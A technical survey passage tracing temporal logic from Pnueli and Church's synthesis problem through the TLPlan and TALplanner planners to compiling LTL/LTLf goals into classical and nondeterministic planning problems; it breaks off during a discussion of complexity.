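# From planning and reactive synthesis with temporal goals to reinforcement learning from specifications

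## Temporal logic, synthesis, planning and learning: the background

Temporal logic is a branch of formal logic for statements about what happens over time, such as that something will eventually occur, that something else never will, or that one condition lasts until another begins. Philosophers developed it in the 1950s. Computer scientists adopted it in the late 1970s to state what a program must do over its whole run. Later they used it to build controllers automatically, guide planning programs and, from about 2014, state objectives for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how to act by trial and error.

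Modern temporal logic begins with Arthur Prior, a philosopher interested in free will and divine foreknowledge, whose 1957 book set out a logic with operators for "sometime in the future" and "sometime in the past". It was another twenty years before the logic was applied to programs. Vardi (2008), in his history of the field, *From Church and Prior to PSL*, calls that step a "big bang" and credits it to a single paper by Amir Pnueli.

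Most earlier work on correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop, so a program was correct if it gave the right output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this leaves out programs such as operating systems. An operating system has no final output, and if it halts, something has usually gone wrong, so its correctness depends on the whole run. Pnueli concentrated on two kinds of property, invariances and eventualities. An invariance holds at every moment, for example that two processes are never in the same critical section or that no instruction ever divides by zero. An eventuality links two moments, for example that every request is eventually followed by a grant.

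He also showed that a machine can check eventualities for any system with finitely many states. To test whether q always follows p, draw the system as a graph and delete every state in which q holds. If an endless run can still start from some remaining state in which p holds, then q may never come and the property fails. If no such run is left, every run from p must sooner or later hit one of the deleted states. (Pnueli counted only fair runs, in which no process waits for ever to take its next step.)

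### Formulas about sequences

Most later work uses linear temporal logic (LTL). Its formulas are built from propositions, which are basic facts that are true or false in a state, such as "the robot is in room a". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true there. If a system passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its trace is the sequence L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and a formula is true or false of that trace. Two states with the same label are therefore interchangeable when evaluating a formula, even if they differ in other ways.

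Formulas combine propositions with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and four temporal operators:

- X φ, "next", is true at position i if φ is true at position i + 1.
- φ U ψ, "until", is true at i if ψ is true at some position j ≥ i and φ is true at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
- F φ, "eventually", is true at i if φ is true at i or at some later position.
- G φ, "always", is true at i if φ is true at i and at every later position.

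Only the first two operators are basic, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0. Pnueli's eventuality becomes G(request → F grant). G(request → (request U grant)) is stricter, since it also requires the request to remain true until the grant arrives.

LTL in this sense is interpreted over infinite traces, which suit systems that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, better than tasks that end. For tasks that end, researchers interpret the same formulas over finite traces and call the result LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi give the exact semantics in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. The definitions carry over, except that "later position" now means a position no later than the last, and X φ is true only if a next position exists. Over an infinite trace, GF φ means that φ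 holds infinitely often, which can express an instruction to a robot to keep patrolling, while FG φ means that φ holds forever from some point on. Over a finite trace, both are true exactly when φ holds at the last position. G(ψ → F φ) keeps its ordinary meaning, that whenever ψ holds, φ holds at the same moment or later, by the end of the trace.

### From a formula to an automaton

Consider a robot that must visit room a, later visit room b, and never touch c, where a, b and c are three distinct places. In LTLf the task is

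F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c.

Since the robot is never in two places at once, the b inside the formula has to come strictly after the a. (If one spot could count as both rooms, a single visit to it would do, because "eventually" includes the present.)

A finite automaton can check a trace against this formula without storing the trace. It reads the labels one at a time and keeps only its current state. Four states are enough: *nothing done*, *a seen*, *both done* and *failed*. The automaton starts in *nothing done*. From there, a leads to *a seen* and c leads to *failed*, while b or an empty label changes nothing, because a visit to b before a does not count. From *a seen*, b leads to *both done*, c leads to *failed*, and any other label leaves the state unchanged. From *both done*, c leads to *failed* and any other label leaves the state unchanged. No label leads out of *failed*. The automaton accepts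 the trace if it is in *both done* when the trace ends.

Suppose the robot starts in a corridor, enters b, goes to a, crosses the corridor and returns to b. The automaton's states after these five labels are *nothing done*, *nothing done*, *a seen*, *a seen* and *both done*, and it accepts. Now suppose the robot starts in a, crosses the corridor, reaches b and then enters c. The states are *a seen*, *a seen*, *both done* and *failed*. This second trace would have satisfied the formula if it had stopped one step earlier. A trace that ends in *a seen* does not satisfy the formula, but some continuation of it would.

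Each state corresponds to what the robot still has to satisfy. In *nothing done*, this is the whole formula; in *a seen*, it is F b ∧ G ¬c; and in *both done*, it is only G ¬c. In *failed*, no continuation can satisfy the formula. The general translation uses the same idea. As Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* explains, each state of the automaton stores a set of subformulas that the rest of the trace has to satisfy.

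An infinite trace has no last state, so acceptance needs a different rule. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on that trace visits an accepting state infinitely often. The four-state machine also works under this rule, with *both done* as its accepting state. Vardi reports that every LTL formula of length n has an equivalent Büchi automaton with at most 2^O(n) states, a result he obtained with Pierre Wolper and Aravinda Prasad Sistla in 1983. The older translation, through first-order logic, could cause a blowup as large as a tower of exponentials with no fixed height.

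The automaton is as useful for choosing actions as for checking. A robot in the corridor should head for *a* if it has not been there and for *b* if it has, so it needs to know the automaton's state as well as its own position. Running the system and the automaton side by side gives the product, in which a condition on histories becomes a condition on states. The same construction works when the system's transitions are random.

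The first major use of this translation from formulas to automata was verification. To check whether a system satisfies φ, one builds the automaton for ¬φ, forms its product with the system, and searches the product for a run that the system can produce and the automaton accepts. Any such run is a counterexample, and if there is none, the system satisfies φ. For a system with m states and a formula of length n, this takes time m · 2^O(n). That is tolerable because the time is linear in m, which is large, and exponential only in n, which is usually small.

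### Church's problem

Verification requires a program that has already been written. In 1957, the logician Alonzo Church posed two problems about circuits whose output depends on past as well as present inputs. The verification problem is to decide whether every trace of a given circuit satisfies a given logical statement. The synthesis problem starts with only the statement and the lists of input and output signals, and the task is to construct a circuit that satisfies the statement whatever inputs arrive, or to determine that none exists.

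Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter for two clients that share a communication bus. Client 1 sends the request r₁ and waits for the grant g₁, and client 2 does likewise with r₂ and g₂. The specification is

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → F g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → F g₂),

so the two grants never coincide and every request gets an answer. One solution is a machine with five states that keeps track of who has asked. Another ignores the requests altogether and gives the bus to each client in turn. The second is entirely correct, since nothing in the specification forbids a grant that nobody asked for. Anyone who states objectives in logic should remember it: synthesis delivers what the formula requires, which may be rather less than its author had in mind.

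Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as an infinite game in which the environment chooses the inputs and the system chooses the outputs. The system wins if the resulting sequence satisfies the specification. A winning strategy picks each output from what has happened so far and wins whatever the environment does, so it is the circuit Church asked for. Büchi and Landweber showed that one can always decide whether the system has such a strategy and, if it has, construct one that needs only finite memory. However, their specifications were formulas of monadic second-order logic, which is more expressive than LTL, and translating those formulas into automata can again take an unbounded tower of exponentials. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer, who studied this complexity in his thesis, called any search for an efficient algorithm "foredoomed".

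LTL made the problem easier, but it was still hard. The first attempts to synthesise programs from temporal formulas, in the early 1980s, looked for a sequence that satisfies the formula and read a program off it. This method ignores the environment, which controls the program's inputs. For example, the specification G(g ↔ X r) requires the output g to be on exactly when the input r will be on at the next step. Many sequences satisfy it, but no program can guarantee it, because the program must choose g before it sees the next value of r. Pnueli (2006) says in *Synthesis of Designs* that such specifications require clairvoyance. A specification is realisable only if some strategy satisfies it against every environment, including a hostile one.

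Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, solved the problem for LTL under this demand. Their method first translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, which may be exponentially larger than the formula. This automaton is in general nondeterministic, meaning that after the same labels it may be in any of several states, and it accepts if one of its possible runs does. A game needs every sequence of moves to lead to one definite position, so the second step makes the automaton deterministic, which may add a second exponential increase in size. The deterministic automaton also needs a more elaborate acceptance rule than Büchi's, because some formulas, such as FG p, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. Finally, the method solves a game on this automaton and turns the winning strategy into a program.

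The total running time is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Ignoring constants, a formula of length 10 gives 2^10, or about a thousand, states after the first step and on the order of 2^1000, a number with about 300 digits, after the second. No general method can avoid this in the worst case, because the problem is complete for the class 2EXPTIME, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in doubly exponential time. Many useful specifications are much easier to handle, and much of the later progress came from restricting the formulas, most successfully to a fragment called GR(1).

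### Four problems with one formula

If an engineer wants the robot to carry out the task with a, b and c, the kind of problem she has to solve depends on what she knows.

If she has the floor plan and a finished program, she has a verification problem. If she has the floor plan but no program, and the robot's moves always work as intended, she needs a plan, which is a single sequence of actions. If other people open and shut the doors, any fixed route may be blocked, so she needs a strategy that covers each case, and finding one is synthesis. If those people can keep the only door to b shut forever, no strategy exists, and she will have to add an assumption about the doors to the specification. If there is no floor plan, or nobody knows how often the wheels slip, the robot has to move about and learn from what happens.

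| Problem | Known at the start | To be found | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A model of the system, including its program | A yes, or a counterexample | Every trace satisfies the formula |
| Planning | A model of the actions and their effects | A plan | The trace that the plan produces reaches the goal |
| Synthesis | The moves open to the system and to an adversarial environment | A strategy | Every trace satisfies the formula, whatever the environment does |
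| Reinforcement learning | The available actions; the model is unknown | A policy, from samples and reward | The expected total of reward is as high as possible |

Planning in its simplest form can be expressed in LTLf. De Giacomo and Vardi write formulas that give each action's preconditions and effects and state that everything else stays the same. They add that exactly one action occurs at each step, describe the initial state, and finish with F goal. A plan exists exactly when some finite trace satisfies all of these formulas. The encoding also works if F goal is replaced by another formula, such as F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c. Planning researchers call this a temporally extended goal, meaning a goal about the whole course of a plan and not only its last state. Searching for one satisfying trace fails as a method of synthesis, but it is sound here because no opponent interferes.

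In reinforcement learning, a learner acts in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions and transition probabilities in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. At each step t the learner receives a number r_t, called a reward, which is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually between 0 and 1. The learner looks for a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … without knowing the transition probabilities. When those probabilities are known, the best policy can be calculated, and researchers count the problem as planning even though it involves chance.

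Reward and formula also measure different things. A trace either satisfies F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c or does not, so a robot that takes fifty steps to complete the errand satisfies it as fully as one that takes ten. If the robot instead receives a reward of 1 on completing the errand, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is about 0.35 for ten steps and about 0.005 for fifty. A learner that maximises the discounted sum may therefore prefer a quick route that risks touching c to a slow one that is certain to satisfy the formula.

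## TLPlan and TALplanner: temporal formulas that prune a planner's search

In planning, the program has a complete model and no opponent, but the number of possible plans still makes the problem hard. If ten actions are available in every state, there are 10^20 sequences of twenty actions. Most of them contain moves that anyone would recognise as pointless, such as picking up a block and putting it straight back.

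A forward-chaining planner searches these sequences by applying each available action to the initial state, then each available action to the results, until some state satisfies the goal. In *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) reduce this search with temporal logic. Someone who knows the domain writes a formula that sensible plans satisfy, and the planner drops any partial plan that has already violated it. Their planner, TLPlan, still takes an ordinary goal, which is a condition on the last state, and uses the formula only to guide the search.

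Earlier planners also took advice from people, but much of it concerned how the planner itself worked. PRODIGY, a planner from Carnegie Mellon University, used eleven rules for stacking blocks. One rule specified how to fill in an action's variables while the planner reasoned backwards from a goal, so whoever wrote it had to understand the algorithm, whereas TLPlan's formulas mention only blocks and towers. Even with all eleven rules, PRODIGY failed on six of ten random problems with nine blocks and on every larger problem that Bacchus and Kabanza gave it.

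### A formula for good plans in the blocks world

The blocks world is a standard test for planners. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and a robot hand moves them one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, stack a block on another, or take a block off another. A block is clear if it has nothing on top and is not in the hand. The goal is a list of facts such as on(a, b), meaning that a is on b.

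TLPlan uses a first-order version of LTL, which adds variables for objects and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"), so one formula can cover any number of blocks. To make it cover any goal as well, Bacchus and Kabanza added an operator called GOAL. GOAL(φ) is true if φ holds in every state that satisfies the goal, so its value depends on the problem and stays the same throughout the plan. Computing that value can require a theorem prover. To avoid this, when the control formula uses GOAL, TLPlan requires the goal to be a list of simple facts and allows only a single fact inside the operator. The planner can then evaluate GOAL(on(a, b)) by checking whether on(a, b) is on the list.

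The formula relies on the idea of a good tower, one that nobody needs to take apart to reach the goal. The predicate goodtower(x) is true if x is clear, the goal does not require the hand to hold x, and nothing below x conflicts with the goal. The last condition works its way down the tower:

- If x is on the table, the goal must not place it on another block.
- If x is on a block y, the goal must not place x on the table, require y to be clear, or require the hand to hold y.
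- If the goal names a block to go under x, that block must be y, and if it names a block to go on y, that block must be x.
- The same conditions must hold for y and whatever is under it.

A tower whose blocks do not appear in the goal at all is also good, since it cannot conflict with anything.

Bacchus and Kabanza build the control formula in three stages. They begin with the rule that a plan should keep its good towers:

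G ∀x (goodtower(x) → X (clear(x) ∨ ∃y (on(y, x) ∧ goodtower(y)))).

The formula requires that if block x is on top of a good tower now, then in the next state x is either still clear or has a block on it that continues the good tower. For example, suppose block B is already on C, where it belongs, and the goal places A on B. The formula rules out taking B off C or putting any block other than A on B.

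Every other tower has to come apart sooner or later, so adding to it only makes work. Let badtower(x) mean that x is clear but goodtower(x) is false. The second rule is

G ∀x (badtower(x) → X ¬∃y on(y, x)).

This still leaves one kind of wasted move. A single block on the table counts as a bad tower if the goal places it on another block, and neither rule prevents the hand from picking it up too early. In the example, D is on the table and belongs on A, but A is not yet on B. If the hand lifts D now, it can only put D down again somewhere useless. The third rule therefore leaves a block on the table until its destination is ready:

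G ∀x (clear(x) ∧ ontable(x) ∧ ∃y (GOAL(on(x, y)) ∧ ¬goodtower(y)) → X ¬holding(x)).

The full control formula joins all three rules with "and". It contains no block names, so a user can write it once and use it for every problem in the domain.

### Progression

The control formula describes a whole sequence of states, but during its search a planner has only the beginning of one. Bacchus and Kabanza treat a finished plan as an infinite sequence by repeating its last state forever. To check whether any continuation of an unfinished plan could still satisfy the formula, they use a procedure called progression. Given a formula f and a state w, Progress(f, w) is a new formula that the sequence must satisfy from the next state onwards.

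| Formula f | Progress(f, w) |
|---|---|
| φ, without temporal operators | TRUE if φ holds in w, otherwise FALSE |
| f₁ ∧ f₂ | Progress(f₁, w) ∧ Progress(f₂, w) |
| ¬f₁ | ¬Progress(f₁, w) |
| X f₁ | f₁ |
| f₁ U f₂ | Progress(f₂, w) ∨ (Progress(f₁, w) ∧ f) |
| F f₁ | Progress(f₁, w) ∨ f |
| G f₁ | Progress(f₁, w) ∧ f |
| ∀x with γ(x): f₁ | The conjunction of Progress(f₁, w) over all objects x for which γ(x) holds in w |
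| ∃x with γ(x): f₁ | The disjunction of Progress(f₁, w) over the same objects |

In the last two rows, γ is a simple condition such as clear(x), which limits the variable to a finite list of objects. The procedure also simplifies formulas as it runs, replacing FALSE ∧ φ with FALSE and TRUE ∧ φ with φ.

Let w₀, w₁, w₂, … be any infinite sequence of states, and let f be any formula whose quantifiers have such limits. The correctness theorem is that f is true at position i if and only if Progress(f, wᵢ) is true at position i + 1. The proof is a row-by-row check of the table. For example, the entry for U is correct because f₁ U f₂ is true now exactly when either f₂ is true now, or f₁ is true now and f₁ U f₂ is true from the next state.

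The planner can progress the formula along a partial plan by applying the theorem at every step. If the result is ever FALSE, no continuation can satisfy the original formula, so the planner can discard the partial plan and all its extensions. Like the state of an automaton, the progressed formula records what the rest of the trace still has to satisfy, but TLPlan computes it only for the states it visits and never builds the automaton. Researchers later used progression to assign rewards to whole histories in MDPs, and also in reinforcement learning.

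Bacchus and Kabanza work through a small case with a simpler control formula. It forbids picking up a block from the table if the goal does not place that block on another:

G ∀x (clear(x) ∧ ontable(x) ∧ ¬∃y GOAL(on(x, y)) → X ¬holding(x)).

Suppose two blocks, a and b, are clear and on the table, and the goal is on(b, a). By the entry for G, progressing the formula gives the original formula joined by "and" to the progression of the part inside G. The planner computes that progression for each clear block in turn.

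For x = a, the block is on the table and the goal does not place it on anything. The left side of the implication is therefore true, and the right side, X ¬holding(a), progresses to ¬holding(a). For x = b, the goal contains on(b, a), so the left side is false and the implication progresses to TRUE. After simplification, the result is

¬holding(a) ∧ G ∀x (clear(x) ∧ ontable(x) ∧ ¬∃y GOAL(on(x, y)) → X ¬holding(x)).

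This means the hand must not hold a in the next state, and the original rule still applies. The hand can first pick up either a or b. If it picks up a, ¬holding(a) progresses to FALSE in the new state and the planner abandons that branch. If it picks up b, the formula does not progress to FALSE, and stacking b on a then reaches the goal.

At each state, TLPlan checks whether the state satisfies the goal, progresses the formula, and prunes the state if the result is FALSE. Otherwise, it applies the available actions and attaches the progressed formula to each successor.

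Progression can miss partial plans that cannot be extended to satisfy the formula. F φ never becomes FALSE, because progression always allows for φ to come true later, even if an earlier action has used up the only fuel that could bring it about. The same happens when φ contradicts itself, since progression does not include a theorem prover. Leaving out these checks keeps the test fast. Without quantifiers, one progression takes time proportional to the length of the formula, whereas deciding whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means exponential time in the worst case. Missing a dead end makes the planner search more but does no other harm.

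An error in the formula itself is more serious. If the control formula progresses to FALSE partway through every plan that reaches the goal, TLPlan finds none of them. Bacchus and Kabanza leave it to the user to write formulas that remove only redundant plans.

### What the formulas were worth

In the main blocks-world experiment, each problem was to turn one random arrangement of blocks into another, and there were ten problems for each number of blocks. TLPlan ran on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro with 128 MB of memory. With all three rules and depth-first search, which follows one line of action as far as it can before trying another, it solved problems with 100 blocks in about 8 minutes. It never backtracked, and its plans were at most twice as long as the shortest possible.

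Breadth-first search tries all shorter plans before any longer one, so the first plan it finds is optimal. With the full control formula, TLPlan found optimal plans for 18 blocks in 42 seconds on average, but it could not solve all the problems with 19. Without the formula, its limit was about 6 blocks, and problems with 7 took more than 1,000 seconds. Both runs used the same program and machine, so the difference is due to the formula alone.

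The comparison with other planners is harder to interpret. The best of them got no further than 11 or 12 blocks. Two of these, Blackbox and IPP, had done best in the 1998 planning competition. They needed more memory than the 256 MB on the 296 MHz Sun workstation where they ran, so Bacchus and Kabanza counted only processor time and left out the time spent moving data to and from disk. Bacchus and Kabanza also compared TLPlan with Blackbox's published results on 30 logistics problems, in which trucks and aircraft deliver packages. Those results came from a slightly faster machine with enough memory. TLPlan took between 0.2 and 15 seconds per problem, while Blackbox took between 0.6 and 1,609. TLPlan's plans were shorter in every case but one, where the lengths were equal.

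The hardware therefore does not explain TLPlan's lead. But Blackbox and IPP received only the actions, the initial state and the goal, while TLPlan also had about a page of advice on the domain. Its lead reflects the value of that advice at least as much as the quality of the planner.

### TALplanner

Jonas Kvarnström and Patrick Doherty of Linköping University wanted a planner fast enough for an unmanned aircraft, and TLPlan impressed them. Their first version of TALplanner imitated TLPlan, including its use of progression. *TALplanner* (Kvarnström and Doherty, 2001) describes a later version that can also check control formulas directly against the states of the partial plan.

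TALplanner uses control formulas written in Temporal Action Logic (TAL), which refers to time points explicitly instead of using operators such as G and X. Suppose a robot with grippers carries balls between rooms. One control rule is that, for every time t, if the robot is not carrying a ball at t and the goal does not place that ball in another room, then the robot is not carrying it at t + 1. The planner can evaluate this rule directly from the two states.

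Direct evaluation raises a problem that progression does not have. A formula that every complete plan must satisfy may be false of the beginning of a good plan. The requirement that all the balls eventually reach room B, for example, is false at the start. TALplanner therefore analyses each control formula before the search and extracts a condition that must already hold for every partial plan. Many rules have the form ∀t φ(t), where φ(t) concerns only the states from t to t + c. For the gripper rule, c = 1. If the last action so far ends at time T, later actions cannot change any state up to T, so the planner can enforce

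∀t (t + c ≤ T → φ(t)).

If φ(t) is false for one of these times, it will remain false however the plan continues.

The planner then compares these conditions with each type of action. Only *pick* can violate the rule about unnecessary lifting, and the planner can check for a violation before applying the action. TALplanner therefore moves the test into the preconditions of *pick* and omits it for *drop* and *move*. This prevents it from generating the bad state, which TLPlan would generate and then reject. Jussi Rintanen carried the idea further by translating whole control formulas into planning operators.

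Direct evaluation also saves memory, because the planner no longer stores a progressed formula with every state it might return to. Kvarnström and Doherty compared the planners on the 30 logistics problems from the 1998 competition, using a 333 MHz Pentium II with 256 MB of memory. TLPlan ran out of memory on two problems and needed almost 17 hours for another. TALplanner with direct evaluation solved each problem in less than 0.7 seconds.

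Most of this gain came from reimplementing the same basic method. On the problem that took TLPlan 60,875 seconds, TALplanner needed 15.4 seconds when it used progression with the same control formulas, a speedup of almost 4,000 times. Direct evaluation, the analysis before the search and some adjustments to the rules together cut the time to 0.29 seconds, a further factor of about 50.

TALplanner also allows actions that take time and can overlap. In TLPlan's basic model, every action leads immediately to the next state. In an extended logistics domain, Kvarnström and Doherty made flight time depend on distance, so that trucks could load while an aircraft was in the air, and gave vehicles limited space. The hardest problem took about 11 minutes, compared with 0.63 seconds in the standard version. They attribute most of the slowdown to the fact that the analysis that fits control rules to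 individual actions did not yet work for actions of variable length.

At the 2000 planning competition, TALplanner competed in a separate track for planners with hand-written knowledge of the domain. Its rivals there included SHOP, whose users describe how to break tasks into smaller tasks, and System R, which works backwards from the goal. All of them ran on a 500 MHz Pentium III with 1 GB of memory. TALplanner won the track's award for outstanding performance and took first place in a lift-control contest sponsored by the lift manufacturer Schindler. TLPlan did not compete because Bacchus was organising the event. In its developers' own tests, TALplanner took under 20 seconds to find a plan of more than 15,000 actions for rearranging 5,000 blocks.

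Both planners can reject a partial plan only because they can compute exactly which states it leads to. Both therefore require deterministic actions and a complete description of the initial state.

### Who did the hard part?

An obvious objection is that the person who wrote the formula had already solved the problem. The blocks world supports this objection, because depth-first search never backtracks once the second and third rules are in place, so very little search remains. Bacchus and Kabanza themselves note that their formula closely resembles a known reactive strategy for stacking blocks, which chooses each move without looking ahead.

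The objection is stronger when the table has room for only three blocks. A simple rule, to move a block to its final place whenever possible, helps with small problems but helps less as they grow, because it doesn't show how to create such opportunities. The formula that lets the planner solve large problems has four parts and prescribes which block to uncover next. Bacchus and Kabanza concede that this formula is "migrating towards a domain-specific program".

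Bacchus and Kabanza reply that the user of any planner already has to describe the actions, and that control knowledge is more knowledge of the same kind. They also argue that it is manageable to write. Undergraduates at the University of Waterloo, most of them taking their first course in artificial intelligence, wrote effective control formulas for their projects. One student built a car-pool planner that produced 50-step plans in about a minute, with formulas that pruned more than 80 per cent of the states generated. The same advice also applies in different domains. For example, a rule against driving to irrelevant places is useful wherever vehicles deliver things. Users can add rules one at a time, since a new rule never undoes the pruning that earlier ones achieve. Bacchus and Kabanza admit that this evidence is largely anecdotal and that they have no definitive answer.

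Their reply is convincing about the effort of writing the formulas, at least for domains in which people will solve many problems. But TLPlan's speed still depends partly on knowledge that people supplied. Bacchus and Kabanza thought that planners would eventually learn much of this knowledge or derive it from the descriptions of the actions. In 2000 this was still a hope. PRODIGY's designers had meant its rules to be learnable, but Bacchus and Kabanza judged that no learning algorithm could yet produce truly effective ones.

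Some later planners learned control knowledge, though seldom as temporal formulas. In 2008 Sungwook Yoon, Alan Fern and Robert Givan published a method that used solved problems to learn how to guide a forward search. It learned heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal, and rules for choosing actions. In a wide range of competition domains, it outperformed the leading planners that did not use learning.

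Other work aimed at generalised policies, which choose actions for every problem in a domain. In 2022 Simon Ståhlberg, Blai Bonet and Hector Geffner trained graph neural networks on sample states to estimate the distance to the goal. They obtained optimal general policies in some domains but failed, as theory predicted, in domains whose optimal policies depend on relations too complex for such a network to represent.

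By 2025 a language model could do part of the Waterloo students' work. Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp used one to write several heuristics for a domain in Python, tested them on training problems and kept the best. A planner using that heuristic solved many more new problems than planners using the best general-purpose heuristics.

Learning heuristics is also safer than learning control formulas, because a faulty control formula can prune every plan. A faulty heuristic makes the planner try states in a poor order, but a complete search can still find a plan.

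## Compiling temporal goals into ordinary planning problems

TLPlan and TALplanner each built temporal logic into its own search program, so using temporal formulas with a newer planner meant building the logic in again. Compilation removes that work. A preprocessor adds facts to the planning problem that record how much of the formula the plan has satisfied so far, and turns the temporal goal into a condition on the last state. Any standard planner can then solve the new problem.

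Rintanen (2000), in *Incorporation of Temporal Logic Control into Plan Operators*, compiled control formulas like TLPlan's into a problem's actions. In one of his package-delivery rules, if a package is in the wrong city and not at an airport, a truck next to it must stay there until the package is on board. The compiler adds a fact meaning "this truck must wait for this package", which becomes true when this situation arises and false when the package is loaded. The truck cannot drive off while the fact is true. The compiler expresses this with conditional effects, which are changes that an action makes only if some condition holds when it is applied. The growth in each action is at most proportional to the length of the formulas, and plans stay the same length.

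Rintanen tried a version of these rules that uses only "next" on four delivery problems. Without advice, TLPlan solved none of them in an hour. It took between 0.33 and 1.94 seconds when it progressed control formulas, and between 0.13 and 0.52 seconds when the advice was part of the actions. IPP, which searches backwards from the goal and cannot read temporal formulas, also benefited. Its time on one problem fell from 1,548 seconds to 15, and it solved two problems on which it had previously run for 22 hours without success. But when Rintanen wrote the rules with "until", IPP did not finish any of the four within two hours, which for two of them was worse than having no advice. He suspected that the cause was how IPP handles conditions containing "or".

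### The task with a, b and c

Many fast planners rely on heuristics that work well only when the goal concerns the last state a plan reaches. In 2006, Jorge Baier and Sheila McIlraith compiled temporal goals into goals of this kind so that these heuristics could be used.

Take the robot that must visit a, later visit b, and never touch c. Its only action is move(x, y), which takes it from x to a neighbouring place y. The automaton for this task has four states, and the compiler adds facts for three of them: nothing-done, a-seen and both-done. The state *failed* needs no fact of its own, because it is the case in which the other three are false. If the robot starts in the corridor, nothing-done is true at the start. The compiler then adds these effects to move(x, y):

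| Destination y | Added effect |
|---|---|
| a | If nothing-done is true, it becomes false and a-seen becomes true |
| b | If a-seen is true, it becomes false and both-done becomes true |
| c | All three facts become false |
| corridor | None |

The new goal is both-done. One solution is to move to a, back to the corridor and then to b. Any route through c deletes all three facts, and no action can restore them, so the planner has to avoid c. A heuristic can also take into account that visiting b alone is not enough, since moving to b achieves the goal only if a-seen is already true.

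Baier and McIlraith's own compiler starts from a nondeterministic automaton. According to Camacho, Triantafillou and colleagues (2017) in *Non-Deterministic Planning with Temporally Extended Goals*, the fact for an automaton state is true exactly when some run of the automaton could have ended there. Several facts can be true at once, so the planner never has to guess which run to follow. The plan succeeds if any of the true facts belongs to an accepting state.

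### Actions with several outcomes

In fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, each action has a list of possible outcomes, without probabilities, and the robot can see which one has occurred. Suppose the door to b sometimes sticks, so that move(corridor, b) either takes the robot into b or leaves it in the corridor. Then no fixed sequence of moves is sure to work, so the solution has to be a policy.

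A policy is a *strong* plan if every execution ends after finitely many steps and satisfies the goal. A *strong-cyclic* plan has to succeed only in fair executions. An execution is fair if, whenever the robot takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, each of the action's listed outcomes follows infinitely often. Trying the door until it opens is a strong-cyclic plan but not a strong one, since the door might stick every time. An execution in which the door sticks forever is unfair, so it doesn't count against the strong-cyclic plan.

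When the goal is about the last state, as it is in the compiled task, an equivalent test is that the policy must still be able to reach the goal from every state it can lead to. If the move towards b could also make the robot skid into c, a policy of trying again would fail this test, because there is no way back from *failed*.

Fairness is a reasonable assumption when the outcomes are random, but not when someone is deliberately holding the door shut. De Giacomo and Rubin (2018), in *Automata-Theoretic Foundations of FOND Planning for LTLf and LDLf Goals*, proved that a policy with finite memory is a strong-cyclic plan exactly when it succeeds with probability 1, whatever positive probabilities the outcomes have. The planner therefore doesn't need to know the probabilities, but it can't guarantee how soon the plan will succeed. If each attempt to open the door has a one in a thousand chance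 of working, the robot will need a thousand attempts on average.

Camacho and colleagues extended Baier and McIlraith's method to nondeterministic actions. Their compiler splits each action into one deterministic action per outcome, adds the automaton's effects to each, and recombines them. For the sticking door, the outcome that puts the robot in b also replaces a-seen with both-done, while the other outcome changes neither fact. A FOND planner then looks for a strong-cyclic plan. The added facts serve as memory in the resulting controller.

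A planner looks for executions that end, so goals over infinite traces need another construction. Suppose a robot must keep returning to room a forever, written GF a. For each accepting state q of the Büchi automaton, the compiler adds an artificial action, continue_q, which is available when the fact for q is true. This action has two possible outcomes. Either the planning goal becomes true and the execution ends, or the robot must take at least one real action before it can use a "continue" action again. Because the planner can't choose the outcome, a strong-cyclic plan must include a way from the second outcome back to an accepting state, which creates a loop. Camacho and colleagues then delete the artificial actions, and the robot follows the loop forever.

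When the robot has to carry on, continue_q also deletes the facts for all automaton states except q. Otherwise the plan might keep reaching accepting states on different runs of the automaton without any single run reaching them infinitely often. Fabio Patrizi, Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner had used a similar technique in 2013, but only for formulas with a deterministic Büchi automaton, which excludes FG p. Camacho and colleagues also solved problems with goals of that form.

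Compiling to a nondeterministic automaton can make the problem exponentially larger than the formula. Camacho and colleagues also tried an encoding that grows only linearly, but it forces the planner to choose immediately which side of an "or" it will satisfy. The formula X p ∨ X ¬p is true of every infinite trace, but if the only action makes p true or false unpredictably, the planner must choose a side before it acts. Neither side is guaranteed to come true, so it finds no plan. In the experiments, even where the linear encoding lost no solutions, it sometimes added about ten times as many facts as the exponential one, and the planner generally took longer.

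These compilers all relied on fairness. *Strong Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning with LTL and LTLf Goals* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) introduced algorithms that find strong plans and methods for proving that a problem has no solution. With such a proof, an engineer knows that she must change the task or add an assumption, whereas if a planner runs out of time, she can't tell whether a solution exists.

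### How hard the problem is

With deterministic actions, a planner can work with a nondeterministic automaton directly, because it chooses both the whole trace and the automaton's run on it. De Giacomo and Rubin show why this fails when actions have several possible outcomes. Take the goal FG p, which over a finite trace means that p is true at the end. On reading p, a nondeterministic automaton may guess that p will stay true. If the policy makes that guess, it needs to foresee outcomes that it does not control. If the environment makes it, the environment can keep guessing wrongly, so the automaton may never accept even when the trace satisfies the goal.

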